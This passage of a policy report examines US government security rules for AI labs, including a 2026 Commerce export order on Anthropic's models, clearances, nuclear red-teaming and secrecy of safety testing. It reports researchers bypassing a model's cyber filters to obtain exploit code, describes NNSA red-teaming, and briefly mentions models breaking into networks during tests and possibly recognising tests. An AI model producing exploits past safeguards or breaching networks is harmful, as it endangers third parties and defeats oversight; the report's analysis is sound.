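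The merger may have made SpaceX less of a defense company. Most of its capital spending now goes to AI, and its largest new contract is with a commercial lab that the Pentagon has shut out.

Other contractors are unlikely to copy the deal. It valued xAI at more than three years of Lockheed's sales, and xAI was not the most valuable lab. SpaceX could make the acquisition because it had a trillion-dollar valuation, a profitable internet business and the same controlling owner as xAI.

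## The June 2026 export restrictions on Anthropic's models

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreigners anywhere in the world from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The Pentagon was already phasing out Claude, and Commerce acted as a regulator rather than a customer, so the order is a useful comparison with the security rules a lab accepts when it takes on defense work.

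### Eighteen days without the models

Anthropic had released the models on June 9. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 went to the public with filters that block most cybersecurity work, while Mythos 5, which has fewer filters, went to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around Fable 5's filters. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order came after the government learned of Amazon's report.

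Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. It required a license before the "export, re-export, or transfer (in-country)" of either model to any destination or any "foreign person", and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. Reuters also saw a copy. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), in the Miami Herald, reports that Lutnick cited a risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get the models. He gave no details of the flaw. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had offered only verbal evidence.

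The order did not tell Anthropic to cut off Americans, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check in real time which users were foreign persons. The export rules define the term by immigration status, so it covers a French student in Ohio but not a green card holder. Corporate accounts were no easier to check, because a company's internal tools and AI agents may send requests on behalf of foreign employees or contractors, as National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer in a lawsuit against the order.

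The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the flaw was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the flaw made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic tested older and weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and found they could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic was testing its own product, but its results are specific enough for others to check, and the government published nothing comparable.

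The restrictions ended in two steps. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reports that on June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations "and their foreign national employees", and to its own foreign staff. On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but the filter also blocks paying customers' harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

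Lutnick's final letter lists three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and gives the company no right to a hearing. Anthropic also promised to give officials early access to its most capable models, assign staff to work with government testers, and set aside computing power for government research.

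Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic again. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted that nobody had explained why Commerce singled out Anthropic. Hegseth welcomed the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. However, the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). That request makes it more plausible that a general worry about cyber capabilities motivated the order, although OpenAI received a request before releasing its model, while Anthropic received an order after releasing its own.

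### What counts as an export

The United States has two main sets of export rules for sensitive technology. The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons, other military items and the technical data needed to make or use them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover most other goods, software and technology, including civilian products with military uses.

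If a lab shows controlled technology to a foreign employee in California, the law treats this as an export to the employee's country, called a "deemed export". The Commerce and State Departments determine that country differently. Suppose an engineer was born an Iranian citizen and is now a citizen of Canada only. Commerce looks at the most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so it would count an export to Canada, which often needs no license. State also counts former citizenships, so it would treat the same disclosure as an export to both Canada and Iran and would normally refuse a license.

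A control on an AI model could apply to several different things:

- **Weights.** These are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run a copy. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls them the cleanest fit for export law. But a user who sends a prompt never receives the weights, so a control on them mostly affects a lab's own foreign researchers.
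- **Outputs.** The EAR's definition of technology includes information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. An answer that explains how to build a controlled cyber weapon might qualify, while a poem would not.
- **Access.** This is the ability to use the running model at all. Lutnick's order covered it, and it has the weakest basis in earlier law.
- **Technical data used in training.** A lab that trained a model on the drawings of a missile's seeker would have to keep foreign staff away from the drawings under ITAR. If the trained model could reproduce them, the lab would probably have to protect that copy's weights in the same way.

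In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put the weights of certain advanced closed models on Commerce's control list. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally removed the entry for weights on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The June order shows that Commerce is prepared to control a particular model even without an entry for weights.

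### The legal basis of the order

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a license for something that previously required none. Commerce had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, but this was the first to cover every foreign person.

The letter cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR allows a license requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second provision is a poor fit for a worldwide ban, because a risk of diversion to Chinese intelligence might justify checks on resellers but less clearly justifies cutting off civilian users in countries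 such as Portugal.

The larger legal problem is whether using a model counts as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that those opinions are still on the bureau's website. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many members thought it lacked that power.

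The government could answer that access to a model leaks the technology behind it. In *distillation*, a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers, and Anthropic itself has accused foreign labs of doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the argument strained. Software engineers can also, with much effort, reconstruct source code from a program's machine-readable version, yet the EAR does not treat showing that version to a foreigner as a deemed export. The comparison is good, though distillation may be a more practical threat than reconstructing source code.

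The order also had few procedural checks. On June 18, four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that section 4817 requires, and whether it had evaluated other models by the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In July, BIS chief Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). He said Commerce had relied on its own risk assessment, and named the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as the office that makes such assessments. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That assessment is hard to reconcile with an emergency, although even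 a strong safeguard can have one dangerous gap.

No court has ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued on June 23 but dropped the case once access returned. In November, BIS took a more conventional approach to remote use, issuing a rule that it describes as covering remote access to advanced chips and servers (BIS, 2026). The rule requires a license to export chips if the exporter knows a data center will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. Because the license is for the chip, a physical object that Commerce clearly may control, the rule doesn't settle whether an answer from Claude is an export.

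### How a company gets a facility clearance

A facility clearance is the government's finding that a company may have access to classified information. A lab needs one for classified contracts, though its model can run on a classified network that somebody else operates. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) handles the process for the Pentagon and many civilian agencies:

1. **A sponsor.** A company cannot apply on its own initiative. A government agency or a contractor that already has a clearance must sponsor it and show that a contract requires classified access.
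2. **Disclosure.** The company reports its owners, directors, foreign debts and foreign income, and signs an agreement to follow the government's security rules.
3. **Cleared managers.** The senior manager, the security officer and the official responsible for insider threats must be US citizens with personal clearances as high as the company's. The chair of the board usually needs one too. Other directors can formally give up access to classified information instead.
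4. **A security program.** The security officer trains cleared staff, keeps the records, and reports suspicious contacts and changes in ownership.
5. **Inspections.** DCSA reviews the company periodically and can suspend its eligibility for new classified work if a serious problem remains. The company needs separate approval to store classified material on its own premises.

Sponsorship makes the first classified contract the hardest to get, because a company without a clearance has trouble winning the work that would justify one. Anthropic's vetting took 18 months. A lab can start sooner by supplying its model through a cleared integrator, as Anthropic did with Palantir, but its uncleared engineers can't see the classified work.

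### Reducing a foreign investor's influence

A company with significant foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) must reduce it before DCSA grants a clearance. The measures get stricter as the investor's power increases:

| Foreign investor's position | Usual measure | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Owns shares but cannot appoint a director | Board resolution | The board identifies the investor and certifies that it will have no access to classified information |
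| Can appoint a director but does not control the company | Security control agreement | At least one cleared American with no ties to the investor joins the board, and a board committee oversees security |
| Controls the company | Special security agreement | Independent American directors outnumber the investor's. Access to Top Secret and some other information may need a finding that it serves the national interest |
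| Controls a company that needs unrestricted access | Proxy agreement or voting trust | Cleared Americans cast the investor's votes. The investor keeps the profits and a say in a few matters, such as selling the company |

DCSA also requires applicants to report any foreign person that owns 5% or more of a class of their stock or provides 5% or more of their revenue. They must also report if foreign customers together provide 30% or more of their revenue. A lab with subscribers all over the world could easily pass 30% without any one subscriber having influence over it. Passing that threshold prompts questions from DCSA but does not disqualify the company.

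### A lab with a sovereign investor and foreign researchers

Imagine a lab with 1,000 researchers, of whom 550 are US citizens, 150 are permanent residents and 300 are on work visas. An Abu Dhabi state fund owns 8% of the shares and may appoint one of the nine directors. The chief executive is British. An Air Force office offers the lab a classified contract and sponsors it for a clearance.

If the lab seeks a clearance for the whole company, the fund's board seat would probably require a security control agreement. If the fund gave up the seat, a board resolution might be enough. The chief executive is a bigger problem, because a British citizen cannot serve as a cleared company's senior manager. The lab would have to appoint an American in that role. It could retain its foreign researchers, but it would need to keep 450 people, including the permanent residents, away from the classified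 work, since normally only citizens can hold a clearance.

A cleared subsidiary makes most of this unnecessary. The lab creates a company with 40 employees, all cleared citizens, and gives it an American chief executive, a separate board, its own offices and isolated computers. The parent formally excludes itself from classified information. The Abu Dhabi fund still owns part of the subsidiary indirectly, so DCSA may ask for a measure to deal with its influence. The parent can still keep its British chief executive and hire whom it likes.

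All 1,000 of the parent's researchers then work on training the model, and the parent sends a copy to the subsidiary, whose staff adapt it with classified data. The staff cannot send the adapted weights back or tell the parent everything they learn. If the model fails in a classified exercise, they may be able to report only that it handles certain long documents badly, and the researchers who could best fix the fault will have to work from that description.

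The subsidiary would not protect against an order like Lutnick's. Such an order would immediately cut off the 300 researchers on visas from the main model, while the 150 permanent residents, whom the export rules treat like citizens, could keep using it. Some of the 300 might be needed to repair the flaw, as Rozenshtein warned about Anthropic.

The real labs resemble this example in some respects. The Pentagon made its June 2025 award to OpenAI Public Sector LLC, a separate company within OpenAI, though the award does not show which OpenAI company holds a clearance. OpenAI's investors include MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund and a partner in its Stargate data-center project. Anthropic has taken money from MGX, the Qatar Investment Authority and Singapore's sovereign fund GIC. It also obtained a facility clearance, so foreign state money does not keep a lab out of classified work. The public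 record does not show what, if anything, the government asked of these investors.

FOCI measures work best against influence exercised through votes and board seats. They may do less to limit the influence of an investor whom a lab hopes will provide more money. In a July 2025 memo that Wired obtained, Amodei acknowledged that Gulf investors could gain "soft power" through the prospect of further investment. This is a realistic worry even when the investor has no board seat, because training a frontier model costs so much.

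### Security duties in the defense acts

Clearance rules protect classified information, and most of what a lab wants to protect is not classified. In section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys. The framework must cover insider threats, theft, tampering with models or training data, supply chain risks, and monitoring. The Pentagon may build on existing cybersecurity rules for contractors, and must add the framework to its purchasing regulations.

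Section 1513 could affect a lab more deeply than a facility clearance would because its definition of covered AI includes source code, trained weights, and the methods and data used in development. The lab in the example could confine classified data to its subsidiary, but it trains the weights at the parent. If the framework required strict vetting of everyone who can copy those weights, the parent's researchers would need vetting too. The Pentagon could avoid this by protecting only the copy it receives, but a thief could then steal nearly the same model from the parent.

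The public record suggests that progress has been slow. The act called for a status report to Congress by June 16, 2026, four days after Lutnick's letter to Anthropic. By late November, the Pentagon does not appear to have written the framework into its contract rules. The October contract templates for language models dealt with political bias. Hegseth's January strategy, which treats many security approvals as obstacles, gives officials little reason to hurry.

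Section 847 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2020 extends the review of foreign ownership to many unclassified Pentagon contracts worth more than $5 million. It generally exempts commercial products and services, so it may cover a lab that builds a military prototype but not one that sells an ordinary subscription. The Pentagon issued internal instructions for these reviews in 2024, but contractors are bound only once the requirement is written into their contracts.

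### Which controls need a defense contract

A lab can avoid clearances, FOCI measures and section 1513 by declining government work, and it can usually confine the first two to a subsidiary. ITAR obligations also come mostly from defense work, because a lab with only civilian customers has little reason to hold missile drawings.

Commerce can impose export controls on a lab's models without having a contract with the lab. At the July hearing, S&P Global reported, Kessler said labs now understand that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model if its developer stays out of the administration's voluntary process for sharing models before release. That process comes from a June 2 executive order, which disclaims any mandatory licensing. A lab may refuse to take part, but after the restrictions on Anthropic's models, refusing would be a considerable risk.

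The government can also review foreign investments in American companies, even if those companies don't sell to the military. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of agencies led by the Treasury, can examine even a minority stake if it brings a board seat or access to sensitive technical information. Its powers are wider for companies with "critical technologies", a category that includes emerging technologies controlled under section 4817. If Commerce used that section against a model again, the lab's foreign investors might face closer review.

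Under the June order, the government got Anthropic to change the safeguards of a product used by the general public and to promise early access to future products. The Pentagon had obtained less as a customer. Its requests shaped Claude Gov, a separate version, but it failed to get Anthropic to remove the last two limits on use. The order gave the government more control over design than any of Anthropic's defense contracts had, but it is not evidence that the company was becoming a prime contractor, because Commerce would have had the same power over a lab that had never sold anything to the military.

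## Nuclear-risk testing and the secrecy of safety research

In April 2024, Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains America's nuclear weapons, to find out whether Claude could help someone build one. Anthropic could not find out alone, because the correct answers to many questions about warhead design are secret, and few people outside the weapons program know enough to recognize them. The project produced a filter for the public version of Claude, but only people with security clearances could see the most important results. Critics worry that as labs take on more government work, the most important results of AI safety research more generally will also be restricted to people with clearances.

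### How the NNSA tested Claude

For a year, NNSA staff "red teamed" Claude in a secure environment, posing as malicious users and trying to get dangerous help from it. They could not simply send Anthropic the graded answers, because the grades could reveal secrets. For example, if Claude had suggested three possible sizes for a component, marking one as correct would have disclosed the real size.

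According to Anthropic, the two sides got around this problem in several steps:

1. The NNSA used what it had learned to write a list of risk indicators. These separate conversations about building weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency prepared the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's team to see it.
2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier that labels conversations as concerning or benign.
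3. Anthropic generated artificial test prompts from examples that the NNSA supplied. It did not want to hand over its users' real conversations. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of prompts at more than 300.
4. The NNSA checked whether the classifier had labeled the prompts correctly. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the cycle.

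Anthropic announced the results in August 2025. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, so 96.2% of its labels were correct.

These figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful. A test with 300 prompts would have had only about 80 harmless ones, and a perfect score on 80 prompts is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of almost 4%. Even a much lower rate would matter in ordinary use, where dangerous conversations are rare. If one conversation in 100,000 were dangerous and the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the others, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms for each real case.

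Anthropic found false alarms when it ran the classifier on a portion of Claude's traffic. During a period of news about nuclear weapons in the Middle East, the classifier flagged conversations that only discussed those events. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly labeled them harmless. The classifier also caught suspicious prompts from Anthropic's own red team, whose members did not know it was running. Anthropic gave no error rates for real traffic.

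The company also did not publish what the NNSA had learned about Claude's knowledge of weapons, which was the original question. Anthropic said in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (a report on the models' abilities and risks) that it does not publish the NNSA's evaluations and that the agency gives it only high-level metrics and guidance. Other labs can copy the filter because Anthropic offered to share its approach through an industry group, but outsiders cannot tell how dangerous Claude would have been without the filter.

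The NNSA may also have been a potential customer. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes the partnership as a search for ways to deploy Claude safely in top secret environments, a purpose that Anthropic's announcement leaves out.

### The rules that can close research

Most American secrets are secret because an official classified them under an executive order. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009, lets officials classify information if its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security. The order covers only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it. A lab's research on its own model therefore normally falls outside the order, but a test the lab runs for the military on a classified network may be covered.

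Secrecy rules are stricter for nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about their design or manufacture is "Restricted Data" unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because no official has to decide to classify it. The government interprets the rule as covering private work too, and in 2001 it classified a privately developed method of enriching uranium with lasers.

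It is uncertain how far the courts would let the rule extend. In 1979 a judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb that its author had based on unclassified sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no appeals court ruled on it. On a broad reading of the Act, a chatbot that worked out a correct design detail from textbooks would create Restricted Data on its company's servers.

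Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can order an inventor to keep a patent application secret if a defense agency decides that publishing it would harm national security. This applies even to inventors who took no government money. In recent years, more than 5,000 of these orders have been in force at a time. They probably matter less to AI labs, which tend to keep their training methods as trade secrets instead of patenting them.

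Contracts can also limit publication of unclassified work. A common Pentagon clause forbids contractors from releasing information about a contract without an official's approval, unless the information is already public or both sides have agreed in writing that the work is fundamental research. The labs' prototype agreements are exempt from this clause, but the Pentagon can negotiate a similar one. Redactions in the agreements make it hard to know whether it has.

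### The dispute over academic cryptography

The government used some of these powers against university researchers in the 1970s. Until then, the National Security Agency (NSA) had done most of the serious American work on codes. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way for two strangers to communicate secretly without first sharing a secret key. The next year, three MIT researchers found a practical system of this kind, RSA, which later helped secure internet payments.

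In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer, who said he was writing as a private citizen, warned the engineers' association IEEE that publishing cryptography research might break arms export rules. MIT stopped mailing copies of the RSA paper for several months while its lawyers considered the question. At a conference that October, Hellman presented two of his students' papers himself, because Stanford's lawyers thought the students would be more exposed to prosecution.

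The patent office, acting on the NSA's advice, imposed a secrecy order in 1978 on a device invented by George Davida of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. It withdrew the order within about two months, after protests. A study group that included the NSA recommended in 1981 that cryptography researchers voluntarily send their papers to the agency before publishing. Some did, but research in the field continued to be published openly.

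The Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher from the same period, is a closer parallel to secret safety work. IBM designed it for civilian use with advice from the NSA, and neither would explain how IBM had chosen its internal tables. Many outsiders suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in them. Around 1990, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a powerful new attack on ciphers and found that DES resisted it surprisingly well. Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, later explained that his team had known about the attack since 1974, had built the tables to withstand it, and had kept quiet after discussions with the NSA.

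The secret work on DES was therefore good, but for about 15 years outsiders could not tell. Designers who did not know about the attack also kept making ciphers vulnerable to it, such as Japan's FEAL. The critics were right about their other main complaint, that the key was too short. In 1998 a civil-liberties group built a machine that found a DES key in less than three days.

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, would find it harder than cryptographers did to work around official secrecy. A mathematician could attack the DES cipher with its published description and a computer, but even a talented outside researcher usually needs the lab's permission to study a frontier model closely.

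### Government tests before release

The Biden administration created CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, in 2023 under the name AI Safety Institute. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to testing in August 2024, and the center later renegotiated both agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new agreements in May 2026.

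Labs often remove or weaken a model's safeguards before giving it to CAISI, a center within NIST, according to the institute's announcement *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. This lets testers measure what the model can do rather than how well its filters hide it. Experts from other agencies may take part, and some of the testing can be classified. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

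The public has seen few of these tests. In late 2024 the center and its British counterpart published their tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, but the center has since published mostly reports on Chinese models. When Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, praised the center's public research in June, both evaluations he cited were of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

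That month the government classified much of its cyber testing. President Trump's June 2 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directed officials to create a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Labs may then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Nondisclosure terms cover the government's access and also protect the labs' trade secrets. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that officials had completed the framework by August.

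A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews while they put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the report. The center still published some reviews. It finished assessing the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on July 8, and NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* summarizes that assessment. Two weeks later, NIST (2026) released an assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, which had completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The best previously tested models had succeeded in six or seven of ten.

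However, the center kept releasing less information. In August, Representative Ro Khanna (2026) complained that it no longer published its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. He also cited reports that it had removed documents about its agreements with the labs. By November the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story. Two former officials told the AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center has no permanent director, and its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

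CAISSI still publishes some of its work through partners. In October, the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark for chemistry risks. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first benchmark from the partnership. A benchmark helps other testers, but it doesn't replace a report on how a lab's unreleased model performed.

It makes sense to keep some results secret, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help an attacker. But the government could publish a score or a general finding without that detail, as it did for Kimi K3. When it publishes nothing, the public depends on the companies for news of the tests. In June, for example, Anthropic reported the center's high opinion of Fable 5's safeguards, but a lab has less reason to report an unfavorable opinion.

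In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets the classified standard and judges models by it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. She proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the evaluations. These centers have secure buildings and don't depend on the labs for money, but they do depend on the Pentagon, so they would be better placed to correct a technical error than to resist pressure from the department.

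### What secrecy could do to alignment research

Alignment research depends on other people being able to repeat experiments. Suppose a lab's cleared researchers find that a model used for intelligence work becomes more confident about a target's identity when earlier messages suggest that the commander wants to strike. They retrain it, and the error rate in their test falls from 20% to 2%. The model may have become more honest, or it may have learned to recognize the test. Outside researchers could try to find out which by writing new prompts, but not if the model, the prompts and the mission are all classified.

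The lab's uncleared staff would face the same barrier as the parent of a cleared subsidiary, even though the next commercial model they train could have the same fault. Some cleared researchers would probably say less than the rules allow, because they could lose their clearance over a mistake. OpenAI's cleared alignment researchers will face this difficulty if they find something important on the Pentagon's networks.

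Officials could also use secrecy to hide embarrassing failures. Executive Order 13526 forbids them to classify information for that purpose, but the rule is hard to enforce when outsiders can't see what they classified. Similar disputes have arisen over weapons testing. Congress passed a law on live-fire testing in 1986 after Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about how well the Bradley Fighting Vehicle, an armored troop carrier, performed. In 2026 the Pentagon stopped publishing reports on its weapons tests, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, had warned in June that the military's push to field new weapons would move faster than its testers could catch problems.

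OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other companies' networks during tests. If those tests had been classified, the labs might have needed government permission to disclose the break-ins, and other labs might not have learned to look for the problem.

Defenders of classified work can point to the NNSA project. Anthropic could not safely test Claude's knowledge of warheads in public, and without secret testing it would have had to guess what to block. The project produced a filter that benefits the public. Similar arguments apply to some biological and cyber risks, although much more of the relevant knowledge in those fields is already in journals.

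They can also say that the labs were never very open. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and methods, citing competition and safety. The company still prohibited military use then. Until May 2024 it also pressed departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it, threatening to take away shares they had already earned. Commercial secrecy kept a good deal of safety research from outsiders before the Pentagon bought anything from the labs.

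Official secrecy is harder to undo than a company's own. A company can change its mind and publish, and a legislature can require it to. An employee who breaks a confidentiality agreement risks a lawsuit, while one who leaks classified information risks prison. Labs could reduce the damage by following the NNSA's method and agreeing in advance on an unclassified product, such as a description of the fault with invented examples. This works better for a filter than for a scientific claim, because users can see whether a filter blocks harmless questions, but readers cannot check a claim without the evidence.

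### Evidence of effects so far

There is little public evidence that defense work has made alignment research inside the labs more secret. The clearest omission from a system card is the results of the NNSA's testing. Anthropic was already withholding those results before it signed its agreement with the Pentagon's AI office, and they concern a model's knowledge of weapons rather than its alignment.

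No alignment researcher appears to have said publicly that they left a lab because classified work kept them from publishing. Caitlin Kalinowski, who resigned from OpenAI after its deal for classified networks, worked on hardware. CAISI has lost two directors, but neither is known to have left over secrecy. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, held the job for four days in April 2026. He had given up equity in Anthropic to take it, but White House officials were reportedly worried about his ties to the company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July.

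Some effects of secrecy would be hidden, because there is no record of a paper that researchers were not allowed to write. But the labs still do most of their alignment research on commercial models with their own money, and none of the main secrecy rules normally covers that work.

The public now learns less from the government's own testing than it did in 2024, and this is the best-documented loss of public information. The White House caused this through its control of a Commerce Department office. The change affects every lab that agreed to testing, including labs that don't sell to the military.

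## Open-weight models for the Pentagon

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, or weights, so anyone can run and alter it without the developer's help. Several of the eight companies in the Pentagon's May 2026 agreements for classified networks publish such models, including OpenAI and Google, which are better known for closed ones. TechSpot interpreted the inclusion of two others, the chipmaker Nvidia and the New York startup Reflection AI, as a push toward open models. Under Secretary Michael called open source "a new effort here at the department", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). If the military has its own copy of a good model, it needs frontier labs less.

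### What Nvidia and Reflection offer

Nvidia gives away a family of models called Nemotron and sells the chips that run them. The smaller models have about 30 billion parameters, few enough to fit on a good laptop when compressed. *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the next generation is due in 2027, and that a shift toward open models would keep Nvidia's hardware at the center of the industry.

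Reflection had not shown the public any model when the Pentagon announced its agreement with the company. Two former Google DeepMind researchers founded Reflection in March 2024. It unveiled its first model, Beam, on October 5, 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*). It released the weights on October 16. Beam has 501 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word), which makes it cheaper to run.

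Pentagon officials may have seen an early version of Beam, but their announcement did not explain why they chose a company without a public product. Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic* reports that Reflection's investors include 1789 Capital, where Donald Trump Jr. is a partner. No public evidence shows that this connection influenced the agreement.

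The Pentagon did not disclose what it would pay either company, "if anything", as Breaking Defense put it, and some of the eight had yet to finish their contracts. Reflection agreed to buy $6.3 billion of computing from SpaceX and another $1 billion from the cloud company Nebius. A $200 million prototype agreement like those the frontier labs signed in 2025 would cover less than 3% of that, even if the Pentagon spent the full amount.

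### What officials want and what they have deployed

Michael mainly wants more than one supplier. After the break with Anthropic, he said the military would "never again" be "single-threaded" with any one model, Defense One (2026) reported. An open-weight model is an unusually secure second source because its maker cannot withdraw it.

Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, gives another reason. He says government agencies worry that their proprietary insights will migrate into the weights of closed models, which would happen if a lab trained on its customers' data. A contract can forbid this, but if the Pentagon ran an open model on its own computers, it would not have to trust the lab to comply.

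There is little evidence so far that the military uses open models widely. GenAI.mil offered only Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*. In September, Michael described what Maven Smart System users thought of Claude's replacements, and Vincent quoted him on ChatGPT and Grok but not on any open model.

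The best evidence of deployment comes from vendors. In June, Palantir introduced a system for running and retraining Nemotron on air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection. Karp said many of Palantir's US customers were already using Nemotron, but ExecutiveBiz's *Palantir Unveils NVIDIA Nemotron-Powered Engine for Agencies* doesn't name a military unit among them. In December, the data company Scale AI said it had retrained a small open model to write intelligence reports for a Pentagon customer. According to Scale AI's *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026), the retrained model beats systems built on frontier models at less than 1% of the cost, and officers can run it in the field without a connection. Scale did not name the customer or the original model, and it gave no scores for the comparison.

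### Llama and gpt-oss

Meta took the first big step in November 2024 by opening its Llama models to American defense agencies and their contractors. Its license had previously prohibited military use. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an older Llama model for intelligence work. Meta said this broke its rules, but it had no way to stop people who had downloaded the weights. Fortune (2024) interpreted the new policy partly as an attempt to present Meta's version of open-source AI as the correct one.

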